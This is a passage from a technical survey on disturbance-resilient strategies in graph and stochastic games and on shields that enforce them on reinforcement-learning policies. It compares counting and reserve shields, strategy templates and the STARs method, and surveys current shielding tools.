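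Weinert concludes that resilience requires no extra memory. This holds for a fixed rule, but a designer who adds a deadline to make the robot respond faster changes the rule, and may then need extra memory both to shorten the wait and to tolerate disturbances.

### Infinite arenas

A program with recursive calls has no fixed limit on the size of its call stack, so a finite graph can't represent all its situations. A pushdown arena can represent them because each of its vertices combines one of finitely many states with the full contents of the stack. In their paper on pushdown games, Neider and colleagues suggest using such arenas to determine how many exceptions a recursive program can tolerate.

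For safety rules, these arenas still have positional optimally resilient strategies, because each vertex has only finitely many outgoing edges. But "positional" now means the move depends on the whole stack, which can grow without limit. The shield therefore needs a program that computes the move from the stack, because a lookup table would need infinitely many rows.

The resilience values can also be far larger than the description of the system. In one example, the environment player picks a number n. The controller can test whether n is divisible by 2 or by 3, and wins at once if n is not divisible by the number it chose. If n is divisible by both, the controller has to enter a countdown, and it loses if n disturbances bring the countdown to zero. The environment player's best choice is 6, so the starting vertex has resilience 6. Adding tests for 5, 7 and 11 raises the resilience to 2,310,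 although the five tests need only 28 states in total. This version uses the stack only as a counter. If the stack can store binary numbers, the same five tests give a resilience of 2²³¹⁰ − 1, because each disturbance lowers a 2,310-bit number by one.

The table gives the cost of the main computations for safety rules, measured against the size of the system's description.

| Question about the starting vertex | Stack used only as a counter | Full stack |
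|---|---|---|
| Can the controller survive infinitely many disturbances? | Polynomial space | Exponential time |
| What is its resilience? | Polynomial space | Triply exponential time |
| How large can a finite resilience value be? | Exponential | Doubly exponential |

Neider and colleagues leave open whether a faster algorithm exists for the full stack and how to compute resilience for parity rules on these arenas.

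The algorithm tests one value of k at a time. It lets the environment player cause disturbances and counts them, and the controller wins if the count reaches k. The starting vertex has resilience of at least k exactly when the controller wins this game. The counter is part of the offline computation, but a shield could also keep one at runtime.

### A shield that counts disturbances

The shield below is new analysis, based on the published resilience values for safety rules on finite graphs. Suppose a designer promises that the robot will survive any K − 1 disturbances from a starting vertex with resilience of at least K. After j disturbances, the robot only has to survive K − 1 − j more. A shield that counts them can therefore allow any move to a vertex v′ with

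r(v′) ≥ K − j.

The proof is the same as for the reserve shield, except that the threshold falls. Each disturbance lowers the value of the current vertex by at most one and the threshold by exactly one, so after j disturbances the value is still at least K − j. The robot is therefore safe as long as j is below K. As before, the shield always allows at least one move. If disturbances depend on the action, the shield must also check that every possible result of a disturbance has a value of at least K − j − 1.

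No shield with the same guarantee can allow the policy more moves than the shield with the counter. If a shield allowed a move to a vertex with a value below K − j, K − 1 − j or fewer further disturbances could defeat it there, for a total of at most K − 1. The counter doesn't raise the resilience of any vertex.

In the corridor with no station, cell i has resilience i. In this example, K = 3 and the robot starts on cell 3. The table compares the counting shield with the reserve shield, which has no counter and here includes forced recovery to cell 3. The last two columns apply once the robot has returned to cell 3.

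| Gusts so far | Lowest cell allowed with a counter | Further gusts it can survive there | Lowest cell allowed without a counter | Further gusts it can survive there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |

If cell i gives a reward of 1/i per step, the counting shield lets the policy earn 1/3 per step at first, 1/2 after one gust and 1 after two gusts. The reserve shield limits the policy to 1/3 throughout, except for the few steps when the policy is climbing back after a gust.

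On a long run, the robot earns more reward with the counter but falls into the pit much sooner on average. Suppose each step has an independent probability p of a gust, and the policy always stays as close to the pit as the shield allows. With the counter, the third gust is fatal, so the robot lasts 3/p steps on average. With forced recovery, it lasts 1/p³ + 2/p steps. For p = 1/1,000, that is 3,000 steps against about a billion. Both shields guarantee that the robot survives any two gusts, but the reserve shield restores this guarantee each time the robot gets back to cell 3. Without forced recovery, the third gust would be fatal under the reserve shield too.

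The counter also relaxes the shield after harmless gusts. If a gust pushes the robot from cell 5 to cell 4, the robot still has more than the required reserve, yet the shield now lets it go down to cell 2. A policy trained under this shield could learn to seek out harmless gusts to reach cells with higher rewards.

The shield can also miscount gusts. It detects a gust by comparing the robot's new cell with the intended one. Missing a gust that leads to the intended cell is harmless, but false alarms are dangerous because after two of them the shield would let the robot onto cell 1, where the first real gust is fatal. If the shield restarts and loses its count, the robot may be on cell 1 with a threshold of 3 and no allowed move. Using min(K − j, r(v)) as the threshold avoids this.

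For a robot that runs for years, the reserve shield with forced recovery is therefore usually the better choice. The counter makes sense when the total number of disturbances has a known limit. If each of two worn parts can fail only once, for example, the robot needs no reserve after the second failure. A designer can also reset the counter whenever the robot returns to a vertex with a value of at least K, which renews the guarantee but removes the extra freedom. Grover and colleagues show that in random environments an optimally resilient strategy may need a counter.

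## Random environments, where a counter can be necessary

In the finite graphs discussed so far, where an opponent chose every uncertain result, a counter of past disturbances could not help the robot survive more of them. Grover and colleagues show that a counter can help when results are random and a rule only has to hold with a certain probability.

### Rules that allow some failures

Their model is a stochastic game with disturbances. Two players choose actions, as before, but each action leads to successor states with given probabilities. At the controller player's states, a disturbance can replace the chosen action with a disturbance action, which has its own probabilities. If the environment player has no states, the model is an MDP with disturbances. The designer knows all these probabilities but not when the disturbances will occur.

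The rule requires that, with a probability above p, the system either avoids the unsafe states or reaches a goal. A strategy can therefore satisfy the rule and still fail on some runs. Disturbances break the strategy if they lower its success probability to p or below.

Suppose a robot must stay on a ledge with probability above 0.5, and each gust knocks it off with probability 0.1. The probability that it is still there is 0.9⁶, or about 0.53, after six gusts and about 0.48 after seven, so seven gusts are enough to violate the requirement. If each gust knocks the robot off with probability 0.001 instead, it takes 693 gusts. Both models have only two states, "on the ledge" and "fallen", whereas on an ordinary graph every finite resilience value is smaller than the number of vertices.

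Grover and colleagues rate a strategy by this number, its breaking point, rather than by the largest number of disturbances it can withstand, because that largest number may not exist. For example, a strategy might withstand every average below 2.5 disturbances per run but not 2.5 itself, and there is no largest number below 2.5. A strategy is optimally resilient if it has the highest breaking point.

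### Four ways to measure the breaking point

| Measure | What it gives |
|---|---|
| Expected total | The lowest average number of disturbances per run that breaks the strategy |
| Worst-case total | The lowest limit on disturbances per run that still lets an opponent break the strategy |
| Expected frequency | The lowest average share of steps that an opponent must disturb |
| Worst-case frequency | The lowest limit on the share of disturbed steps that still lets an opponent break the strategy |

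On the ledge, the worst-case total is 7, but the expected total is 5. An opponent can toss a coin before each run. On heads it sends gusts until the robot falls, which takes ten on average, and on tails it sends none. The robot falls in half of all runs, and the opponent sends an average of five gusts per run. Grover and colleagues recommend the expected total for frequent disturbances, but warn that it can hide rare cases where a few disturbances are enough to cause a failure.

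They illustrate the difference with a system that must reach a goal with probability above 0.4. A disturbance in the first state, s₀, makes it fail half the time and otherwise takes it to s₁, where a second disturbance makes it fail for certain. One disturbance still leaves a success probability of 0.5, so the worst-case total is 2. They give the expected total as 1.1, based on an opponent that always disturbs in s₀ and disturbs in s₁ with probability 0.2. This opponent causes an average of 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 1.1 disturbances and lowers the success probability to exactly 0.4.

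However, the paper defines the expected total as the lowest average any opponent can achieve, and 1.1 does not appear to be the lowest. An opponent could leave 40% of runs alone and disturb the rest at every opportunity. At least 60% of runs would then fail, with an average of 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9 disturbances. The worst-case total is still 2.

The frequency of disturbances matters when no finite number of them can break the strategy. Suppose a robot in a corridor without a pit has to reach cell 5 once. It moves forward one cell per step, but a gust pushes it back one cell instead. Any finite number of gusts only delays it. To keep it away forever, an opponent must disturb half of all steps. If each gust pushes the robot back two cells, disturbing a third of all steps is enough. The total number of disturbances is ω in both cases, so only the frequency shows that the robot copes better with the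 weaker gusts.

The worst-case frequency excludes runs that have probability zero. In an example from Grover and colleagues, a disturbance leaves the system in the same state with probability 0.1, so a run could have a disturbance at every step. But the share of disturbed steps is 10/19 in almost every run, so they use 10/19 as the worst-case frequency.

For safety rules, the frequency of disturbances doesn't help the designer, because a violation happens at a definite step and needs no disturbances afterwards. But in a random environment the worst-case total can be ω, which is impossible for safety rules on a finite graph without chance. Suppose the robot on the ledge only needs some chance, however small, of staying there. To break this rule, an opponent must make it fall with probability 1. No fixed number of gusts is enough to do that, although the opponent needs only ten gusts per run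 on average.

### Adding a counter to the state

To compute the worst-case total, Grover and colleagues choose a limit k and build a larger game, called the unfolding. Each state s becomes k+1 copies, (s, 0) to (s, k), where the second entry is the number of disturbances still available.

When the controller player picks action a in (s, i), the game moves to an extra state (s, i, a). There, the environment player can let the action go ahead with its usual random results, leaving i unchanged. If i is above 0, it can instead pick a disturbance action, which has its own random results and lowers i by one.

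The unfolding is an ordinary stochastic game, with no separate disturbances. If play starts at (s₀, k) and the environment player can lower the success probability to the threshold whatever the controller does, then k disturbances can break every strategy.

One of the paper's examples can be pictured as a robot that must reach a depot with a probability of at least 0.75. It first tries a shortcut, which leads to the depot half the time and to a fork otherwise. A gust on the shortcut always sends it to the fork. From there it can take a tunnel, which leads to the depot half the time regardless of wind, or a bridge, which always leads to the depot unless a gust blows the robot off.

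The table gives the success probability from each place if the robot acts as well as possible and the gusts come at the worst times.

| Gusts still available | In the tunnel | On the bridge | At the fork | At the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The opponent picks the worse of two results for the robot at the start, and the robot picks the better of the two routes at the fork. If the opponent has one gust and uses it at once, the robot reaches the fork with no gusts left and is certain to succeed. If the opponent saves the gust, the robot's success probability is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, which still meets the requirement. With two gusts, the opponent can use one at the start and keep the other for the bridge, which lowers the success probability to 0.5, so the highest possible breaking point is 2.

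### Why the strategy has to count

The strategy with a breaking point of 2 takes the bridge if a gust has already come and the tunnel if not. Grover and colleagues show that no memoryless strategy reaches 2. If the robot always takes the tunnel, one gust at the start lowers its success probability to 0.5. If it always takes the bridge, the opponent saves the gust for the bridge, which also lowers the probability to 0.5. Choosing at random helps, but not enough. The best memoryless strategy takes the bridge a third of the time, which guarantees a success probability of 2/3.

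In the table, the bridge is better than the tunnel when no gusts remain and worse when one does, so the best route depends on how many are left. On an ordinary graph, by contrast, a vertex with higher resilience is at least as good for every number of remaining disturbances, so Neider and colleagues could do without a counter in parity games. A probability threshold gives value to partial success, such as the tunnel's 0.5, so neither route has to be better in every case.

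A counter is also enough memory for the worst-case total. If the highest possible breaking point is k, some optimal strategy depends only on the current state and a counter with k+1 values, because both players have optimal strategies without memory in the unfolding. In the depot example, two values are enough, because the robot only has to track whether the first gust has come.

The opponent may also have to count how many disturbances it has left. In another example from Grover and colleagues, three disturbances can break a strategy, but only if the opponent doesn't disturb in a certain state while it has three left and does disturb there once it has two or one. An opponent limited to three disturbances can't break the strategy if it always makes the same choice in a given state. A tester who injects faults based only on the current state would therefore overestimate the strategy's tolerance.

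According to the paper, the best strategies for the other three measures need no memory, though the one for the expected total may have to make random choices. The proof for the worst-case frequency considers the opponent's strategy. When no finite number of disturbances is enough, the opponent has to keep the system in some region forever, and the way to do so with the least frequent disturbances depends only on the current state.

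A counting strategy also has to detect each disturbance. Comparing the robot's position with the intended one doesn't work at the fork, because either a gust or ordinary bad luck on the shortcut may have put the robot there. The paper's model avoids this problem by recording disturbance actions in the history available to the strategy. A real robot would need something like a wind sensor. Without one, it has to treat both cases alike, so it can guarantee only 2/3 against one gust, and the breaking point drops from 2 to 1.

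### What the computation costs

The table gives the paper's complexity results. The column for evaluation assumes a strategy without memory.

| Measure | Evaluating a given strategy | Finding the best strategy | Memory for the best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total | Polynomial time | As hard as stochastic shortest paths in games | None |
| Expected frequency | Polynomial time | As hard as stochastic shortest paths in games | None |
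| Worst-case total | PSPACE | PSPACE | Counter with k+1 values |
| Worst-case frequency | Polynomial time | NP | None |

The expected total counts each disturbance as 1 and everything else as 0. Minimising it is a stochastic shortest path problem, which means reaching a target with the smallest average total. Here the targets are the states where the controller has failed, and the opponent must reach them with at least the required probability. For a given strategy, a linear program solves this problem exactly. Finding the best strategy requires solving a two-player version, and the methods that Grover and colleagues use for it only approach the exact value.

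For the worst-case total, the program solves one problem for each number of disturbances, starting with zero, and reuses each solution in the next. These problems are linear programs when the strategy is given and quadratic programs when finding the best one. PSPACE means the memory needed grows only polynomially, although the running time may be exponential. A designer who wants to survive three or ten gusts can reasonably let the running time grow with k itself instead of with the number of digits in k. Evaluating a strategy then takes only polynomial time, and finding the best one takes polynomial time with access to a solver for NP problems.

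To compute the frequencies, the program first finds the regions where an opponent can keep the system away from the goal forever, and the share of steps the opponent must disturb in each. Suppose chance sends a robot into one of three such regions, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, where the required shares are 1/10, 1/4 and 1/2. To break the rule, the opponent must keep the robot from the goal in at least 70% of runs. The algorithm for the worst case first removes the region with the highest required share. The other two still cover 80% of runs, but removing the region at 1/4 as well would leave only 50%, so the worst-case frequency is 1/4. The expected frequency is 0.5 × 1/10 + 0.2 × 1/4 = 0.1, which is lower because the opponent can give up on the other 30% of runs, and these count as zero in the average.

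The long-run averages inside these regions are mean payoffs, and algorithms for mean-payoff games are still improving. *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games with a Fixed Number of Random Positions* (2026) is a recent example. Such an algorithm could speed up computing these averages for systems where only a few states involve chance.

Grover and colleagues expect modern solvers for NP problems to scale well, but report no experiments or running times. They leave partial observation, several agents and rules beyond safety and reachability to future work, so thresholds on recurring goals, such as "keep returning to the charger forever with probability 0.9", remain open. In a related paper, *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems*, Berthon, Katoen and colleagues (2026) determine how hard it is to check whether several agents with bounded memory and limited observations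 still meet a probabilistic rule under perturbations.

### Choosing between a worst-case graph and a probabilistic model

If a safety rule must hold with certainty, the designer loses nothing by using an ordinary graph. Any possible path to an unsafe state breaks the rule, however unlikely it is, so the designer can let the environment player choose every random result. The worst-case total equals the resilience on that graph, and the strategy needs no counter. The expected total is useless for such a rule because an opponent can break the rule by disturbing one run in a million or fewer, which makes the expected total arbitrarily close to zero.

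For goals the system has to reach, an ordinary graph can be far too pessimistic. Suppose a door opens with probability 0.5 at each attempt. A robot that keeps trying gets through with probability 1, but the graph treats the door as controlled by an opponent, who could keep it shut forever, so the robot's resilience would be 0. A probabilistic model avoids this problem if its probabilities are roughly right. Shields for MDPs with unknown probabilities have to estimate them from data.

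A higher breaking point can also make the system less reliable in normal use. In the depot example, the counting strategy takes the tunnel unless a first gust has come, so it fails in a quarter of runs without gusts. A robot that always takes the bridge never fails without gusts, although its breaking point is only 1. If gusts are independent and have a 1% chance of occurring on the shortcut and on the bridge, the counting strategy fails in about 25% of runs and the bridge strategy in about 0.5%. The counting strategy does better only if the chance of a gust is above 50%.

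Minimising the risk of failure directly is therefore better if the designer knows how often gusts come. Otherwise, the designer needs to choose the threshold as carefully as the count. With a threshold of 0.9 instead of 0.75, no strategy for the depot has a breaking point above 1, and the counting strategy breaks the rule even without gusts.

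## Enforcing the strategy on a learned policy

To enforce an optimally resilient strategy without losing the policy's skill, the designer has to decide whether the shield is active during training or only at deployment, and whether it imposes a single move or lets the policy choose from a set of moves.

### During training or only at deployment

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* presents TempestPy, a Python library that can mask the forbidden actions before the policy chooses (a pre-shield) or replace a forbidden choice afterwards (a post-shield). Masking requires a training algorithm that supports it, while replacement works with any algorithm but can bias learning. Suppose a robot in the corridor tries to step from cell 3 to cell 2 and the shield makes it stay. The algorithm may attribute the reward for staying to the step, and the policy then keeps proposing that step.

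A designer can also add the shield to a finished policy, which is convenient but can greatly reduce reward. Suppose the robot earns 1 per step on cell 1, next to the pit, and 1/2 per step on cell 5, with a discount factor of 0.99. Starting from cell 5, its discounted return is 50 if it stays and about 96 if it walks to cell 1, so training without a shield teaches it to walk. The designer then adds the reserve shield with K = 3, which keeps the robot on cells 3 to 5. The robot walks to cell 3 and then proposes cell 2 at every step. The shield overrides it each time, so it earns nothing. A policy trained under the same shield would stay on cell 5, earn 1/2 per step and need no interventions. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also notes that shields that correct a policy after training keep the system safe but may force it into suboptimal behaviour.

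Experiments support shielding during training. In the Seaquest game, Georgescu and colleagues found that every agent trained with a shield, even a suboptimal one, learned faster and performed better than the agent trained without one. In their mine pump task, the algorithms that strictly enforced the rule about high water converged faster, probably because that rule agreed with the reward. The TempestPy experiments averaged five training runs in each of two grid worlds. On a slippery path beside lava, the shielded agents earned high rewards early and had few accidents, while the unshielded agent reached a reasonable reward but kept sliding into the lava. In the other world, the unshielded agent never learned to avoid a patrolling opponent.

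The drawback is that the policy adapts to one particular shield. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the first shield update, after 1,000 training episodes, lowered the reward, which recovered as the policy adjusted. A policy that has stopped learning can't adjust, so if the designer raises K or adds a disturbance edge after training, the lost reward may not come back without retraining.

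The number of interventions also affects how often disturbances occur, because a missed intervention is a disturbance. If one check in 10,000 fails to take effect, a policy that proposes a forbidden move at every step will get one through about every 10,000 steps. If the policy proposes forbidden moves at only one step in 100, that interval grows to about a million steps.

### One replacement move or a set of allowed moves

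*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) defines a post-shield by a permissive strategy, which lists the allowed actions in each state, and a deterministic strategy, which supplies a replacement when the policy picks an action not on the list. The shield is correct if the permissive strategy wins and every replacement is on its list. For a safety rule, the designer can use the reserve shield's list and take replacements from the optimally resilient strategy, which never moves to a vertex of lower resilience.

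If the designer uses the single strategy for both purposes, the shield overrides the learned policy whenever it disagrees with the strategy, even when the policy's action is harmless. A strategy that stays on cell 5 would stop the robot from stepping to cell 4, although a reserve of K = 3 permits that step.

The choice of replacement action also affects the reward. TempestPy lets the designer use a fixed action such as braking, the least risky action, or the allowed action with the highest value under the policy. Suppose cell i gives a reward of 1/i per step, K is 3, and the policy always moves the robot toward the pit. If the replacement is to stay, the robot remains on cell 3, where the shield intervenes at every step and the robot receives 1/3 per step. If the replacement is to step away from the pit, the robot alternates between cells 3 and 4. The shield then intervenes half as often,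 but the robot receives an average of only 7/24 per step, or about 0.29.

Some shields are penalised for interfering. *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (2020) describes a simple version that assigns a penalty of 1 to each changed action and weighs this against a performance measure, such as how evenly cars queue at a junction. *TEMPEST* (2021), which describes the tool underneath TempestPy, combines the interference and performance penalties into one long-run average and minimises it. Such a shield may intervene because the policy is performing badly, even when nothing is unsafe. To keep a tolerance guarantee, the designer would have to restrict this optimisation to moves that the reserve shield allows.

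### How long a correction lasts

The k-stabilizing shields of Bloem and colleagues limit interference differently. Suppose the farm road has a green light and the controller outputs green for both the farm road and the highway. The shield can correct this to red for both, or to green for the farm road only. It can't determine which output was intended, and this affects what the controller may do next, because both roads must have red before green passes from one to the other. The shield therefore tracks both possibilities until a later output rules one out. If the next output is green for the highway alone, the shield treats red for both as the intended output.

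After an error, a k-stabilizing shield may deviate from the controller for at most k consecutive steps. If the controller makes a second error during this period, the shield enters a fail-safe mode in which it still enforces the rules but no longer tries to keep its deviations small.

A smaller value is better for this k and a larger value is better for the resilience k, but neither k determines the other. For example, in the corridor without a station, the winning-region shield and the reserve shield with K = 3 can both correct a bad proposal by changing one action, but they tolerate different numbers of gusts.

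Later designs refined the limit on interference. *Synthesis of Admissible Shields* (2019) describes a shield that ends each deviation in as few steps as possible. If the shield can't guarantee this end by itself, it relies on the controller's cooperation. *Specification and Optimal Reactive Synthesis of Run-time Enforcement Shields* (2019) covers several such limits in one framework and builds shields that minimise the expected deviation over the next H steps.

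### Strategy templates

When a robot must achieve a goal repeatedly, a list of allowed moves can't express that the robot may wait for any finite time but not forever.

A strategy template can. Anand, Nayak and Schmuck (2023), in *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games*, describe a large set of winning strategies by three kinds of condition on the controller's edges:

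- The controller never uses a forbidden edge (the paper's term is "unsafe").
- It uses a co-live edge only finitely often.
- A live group is a set of edges. If the play visits the starting vertices of these edges infinitely often, the controller must use at least one edge of the group infinitely often.

In the corridor with the station on cell 3, the edge from cell 1 into the pit is forbidden. The edges 2→3 and 4→3 form one live group, and 1→2 and 5→4 form a second. A robot that stays on cell 5 forever violates the second group's condition. A robot that shuttles between cells 4 and 5 forever satisfies the second group's condition but violates the first's. A robot that waits a thousand steps on cell 5 before each trip to the station satisfies both.

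Suppose cell 5 is dusty and the robot may visit it only finitely often. The edges 4→5 and 5→5 are then co-live, which means the robot must eventually stop taking them.

The algorithm finds the groups by working backwards from the goal. It first collects the edges the controller can take into the goal from outside, then the edges leading to the vertices it has just added, and so on. Computing a template has the same worst-case complexity as solving the game for a single strategy.

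The designer can also easily combine templates for several rules by merging their conditions. If the conditions conflict, for example because a vertex's only live edge is also co-live, a new computation is needed. The method can miss solutions, but in tests on 1,400 games with several parity rules, it found the full winning region every time. When rules arrived one by one, it was much faster than an existing solver that had to start again for each.

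If an edge disappears, the controller can often switch to another without a new computation. In one of the paper's examples, two edges leave a vertex and either leads to the goal. If a strategy has always used the first and that edge fails, the controller can use the template to find that the second also works. Anand, Nayak and Schmuck call this the complement of the problem with disturbance edges, because a jammed wheel removes moves that the controller could have chosen, whereas a slip adds a move that it did not choose. A template computed for the original game ignores slips. The one for the corridor lets the robot visit cell 1 any number of times, although a single gust there is fatal.

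### Blending the policy with its obligations

A template sets no deadline, so a policy could postpone the station for as long as it runs. Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the STARs*, turn templates into a shield that makes the policy keep its obligations. (STARs stands for strategy-template-based adaptive runtime shields.) The policy must supply a probability for each action. At every step, the shield does the following:

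1. It sets the probability of every forbidden action to 0.
2. It lowers the probability of a co-live action by γ times the number of times the system has used it.
3. It raises the probability of each action in a live group by γ times the number of visits to the group's starting states since the system last used the group.
4. It sets negative results to 0 and rescales the rest to add up to 1.
5. It removes every action whose probability is at most a small threshold θ, rescales again, and draws an action.

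The enforcement parameter γ controls how quickly the obligations outweigh the policy's preferences. Suppose the robot is on cell 4, next to the station on cell 3, and the policy gives probability 0.9 to staying, 0.05 to moving to the station and 0.05 to moving to cell 5. With γ = 0.1, after ten steps on cell 4 the station's weight is 0.05 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.05. The weights add up to 2, so the robot moves to the station with probability 0.525. With γ = 1, the robot has the same probability of moving there after one step.

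The threshold θ sets a deadline for the visit. If γ = 0.1 and θ = 0.01, the probability of staying falls to 0.9/90 = 0.01 after 890 steps without a visit. The shield then removes the option to stay, leaving only the move to the station.

The only history the shield stores is one counter for each co-live edge and one for each live group. These counters are effectively bounded, because a co-live edge has no weight left after at most 1/γ uses and a live-group counter cannot exceed about 1/(γθ). A restart that erases the counters only delays the goals, but it lets the robot use the co-live edges again. If restarts never stop, the robot could use those edges infinitely often.

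Anand and colleagues prove that the shielded policy satisfies the parity rule from every state in the winning region. This holds for every run if the designer computed the template with an opponent choosing the random outcomes, and with probability 1 if the outcomes stay random. The shield needs the graph of possible transitions but not their probabilities. If the policy is deterministic, the designer must first give every action a small probability.

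The paper also shows that, for any ε above 0, the designer can choose γ and θ small enough that the shield lowers the expected discounted reward by less than ε, provided that the controller can satisfy the rule from every state. Because average reward depends on the whole infinite run, the guarantee for it also requires that the system can get from every state to every other. If the station is behind a one-way door and the reward is on the near side, the shield eventually sends the robot through the door, however small γ is, and its average reward falls to zero. For parity rules with more colours, the controller must also be able to get from every state with an odd colour to one with a higher even colour.

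Under these conditions, any policy that gives every action a positive probability will reach the goal infinitely often with probability 1, even without a shield. The visits may be extremely rare, though, so the shield's practical benefit is to make them more frequent.

For the FactoryBot experiments, Anand and colleagues generated 383 random grids, from 5 by 5 to 13 by 13 cells, and trained a policy on each to maximise average reward without regard to the goal. The rewards were between 0.7 and 0.9 grid widths from the goal in 189 of the grids, and between 0.1 and 0.2 in the other 194. Each run lasted 100,000 steps. They compared the shield with a naive method that adds random variation to the policy. For a similar average reward, the robot visited the goal much more often under the shield, and the naive method could not raise visits above a low level. A larger γ led to more visits and less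 reward, and both effects were stronger when the goal was far from the rewards. The paper presents these results as curves. It doesn't compare STARs with other shields, because the closest tools were not accessible.

A second test used a simulated lunar lander that had learned to land safely but not always on its pad. The shield steered it to the pad. The paper provides recordings of this test instead of measurements.

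The shield can also adapt to broken actuators. If an action is permanently unavailable, the shield marks it as forbidden and resolves any conflicts this causes. If the failure is temporary, the shield excludes the action until the actuator works again.

### A template for each level of resilience

A designer can make the shield tolerate disturbances as well by combining these templates with the resilience values. This construction is new and follows from the published results. For each level k, the designer computes a template for the game in which the controller must satisfy the original rule and avoid every vertex with resilience below k. At a vertex v, the shield uses the template for level min(K, r(v)), where K is the reserve.

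| Level | Cells | Forbidden edge | Live groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 5 | 1→0 | {2→3, 4→3} and {1→2, 5→4} |
| 2 | 2 to 5 | 2→1 | {2→3, 4→3} and {5→4} |
| 3 | 3 to 5 | 3→2 | {4→3} and {5→4} |

These are the templates for the corridor with the station on cell 3. With K = 3, a robot on cells 3 to 5 can move freely among them as long as it keeps returning to the station. If a gust pushes it to cell 2, the shield switches to the level 2 template, under which the robot must eventually go back to cell 3.

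The proof is like the one for joining plans into a positional strategy. The forbidden edges ensure that only disturbances lower the level, so a robot that starts at level k and meets fewer than k disturbances eventually follows a single template forever. The template's conditions on co-live edges and live groups don't depend on any finite prefix of the play, so the controller wins the whole play.

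Computing the templates adds little work because the resilience algorithm already solves the games that need them, one for each level. A solver that returns templates can therefore produce both the resilience levels and the templates in one pass. If the disturbances depend on the action, the shield must also forbid any action whose outcome under a disturbance could lower the level by more than one.

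With γ = 0.1 and θ = 0.01, a policy could keep the robot on cell 1 for hundreds of steps after two gusts, and a third gust at any of those steps would be fatal. STARs allow γ to change while the robot runs, so a shield could use a much larger γ below level K to bring the robot back sooner.

Several points remain open:

- The reward guarantee for STARs assumes that no disturbances occur, and nobody has extended it to a shield that switches between templates.
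- For vertices with resilience ω+1, the template has to come from the rigged game, because disturbances may never stop. A counter there should reset only when a move from its live group succeeds. If it resets whenever the shield sends the command, gusts could block every attempt while the shield treats the obligation as met.
- Combining rules can destroy the tolerance that each has separately. Suppose the robot must keep visiting cell 1 or cell 5, and may visit cell 5 only finitely often. Cell 5 has resilience 5 under the first rule and 4 under the second. With both rules, the robot has to keep visiting cell 1, so the resilience is 1. The templates for level 4 reveal the problem, because 4→5 is live in one and co-live in the other, but the designer then has to recompute the levels for the combined rule.

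In *Quantitative Strategy Templates*, Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025) let a template's allowed edges depend on the remaining credit, such as battery charge, with more credit making more edges available. Similarly, a shield that counts disturbances allows more moves when fewer disturbances are left to survive. In *Towards Actionable Strategy Certificates in Stochastic Parity Games*, Baier, Cauquil and colleagues (2026) combine a template for the goals inside a safe region with a certificate that the system stays in that region with at least a given probability. They explain that probability thresholds are hard to express as conditions on single moves, because a move's effect on the total probability depends on later choices and chance.

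*Concurrent Permissive Strategy Templates* (Anand, Baier and colleagues, 2026) extends templates to games where both players move at once, as when wind changes while a drone is landing. The extension covers three simple kinds of rule but not parity rules in general.

### What has been published

A search of preprints found no shield built from optimally resilient strategies, though a single search could have missed one. It returned the paper by Neider and colleagues and several ordinary shields.

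*Winning Strategy Templates for Stochastic Parity Games towards Permissive and Resilient Control* (Phalakarn, Pruekprasert and Hasuo, 2024) extends templates to games with random results. Its title is the closest match to this topic, but it is misleading, because "resilient" here means that the controller can adapt when requirements change or actions become unavailable. The games have no disturbance edges, and the paper doesn't count failures.

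Phalakarn and colleagues also propose a way to draw random moves from a template, which an implementer should treat with caution. Each use of a co-live edge multiplies its weight by a factor α below 1. They conclude that the system uses the edge infinitely often with probability zero, but this does not appear to follow. Suppose α is 1/2 and a vertex has one co-live edge and one ordinary edge, both with initial weight 1. After n uses, the probability of choosing the co-live edge is 1/(2ⁿ + 1), and it stays there until the next use. If the play keeps returning to the vertex, the system is therefore certain to use the edge again, however many times it has already done so. STARs avoid the problem because they subtract a fixed amount, which brings the weight to zero after finitely many uses.

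### Current tools

The table compares TempestPy, Uppaal Coshy and Marg, the prototype for STARs. Uppaal Coshy (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) builds shields for systems that mix continuous motion with discrete events.

| | TempestPy | Uppaal Coshy | Marg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Finite MDP or stochastic game | Continuous or mixed system on a grid | Graph of a finite MDP |
| Rule | Limited risk of reaching an unsafe state | Never reach an unsafe state | Any parity rule |
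| Guarantee | Bound on the risk of each action in the model | Statistical | Every run, or probability 1 |
| Published measurements | Reward and violations during training | Synthesis time, shield size and test runs | Reward and goal visits |

TempestPy's threshold applies to each action and is based on the best possible behaviour afterwards, so it does not limit the risk of a whole run. Suppose a robot can brace, which is safe, or stand loosely, which makes it fall with probability 0.01. A threshold of 0.01 allows both. A policy that always stands loosely falls after 100 steps on average, even though each action met the threshold. A threshold of 0 avoids this problem. TempestPy stores every state individually, which restricts it to small models, and its paper gives no synthesis times.

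Uppaal Coshy divides the continuous state space into cells and simulates the system from sample points in each cell to find the possible transitions. The simulations can miss some transitions, so Brorholt and colleagues test the finished shields statistically. They also merge neighbouring cells that allow the same actions, which leaves fewer cells to store on small onboard computers.

| System | Cells | Synthesis time | Regions after merging | Merging time |
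|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 1,430,000 | 218 s | 2,972 | 53 s |
| Voltage converter | 136,800 | 1,430 s | 571 | 21 s |
| Random walk | 40,000 | 82 s | 60 | 1.5 s |
| Water tank | 168 | 0.1 s | 24 | 0.1 s |

Synthesis took longer for the converter than for the ball, despite far fewer cells, because the converter's behaviour is more random and the tool ran 20 simulations from each sample point instead of one. Describing the ball by its energy instead of its height reduced its grid to 1,300 cells and its synthesis time to 5 seconds.

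None of the four shields failed in 10,000 test runs. At 99% confidence, the probability of failure in a run is therefore at most 0.053%. The paper describes the shields as at least 99.47% safe, which is probably a typo for 99.947%.

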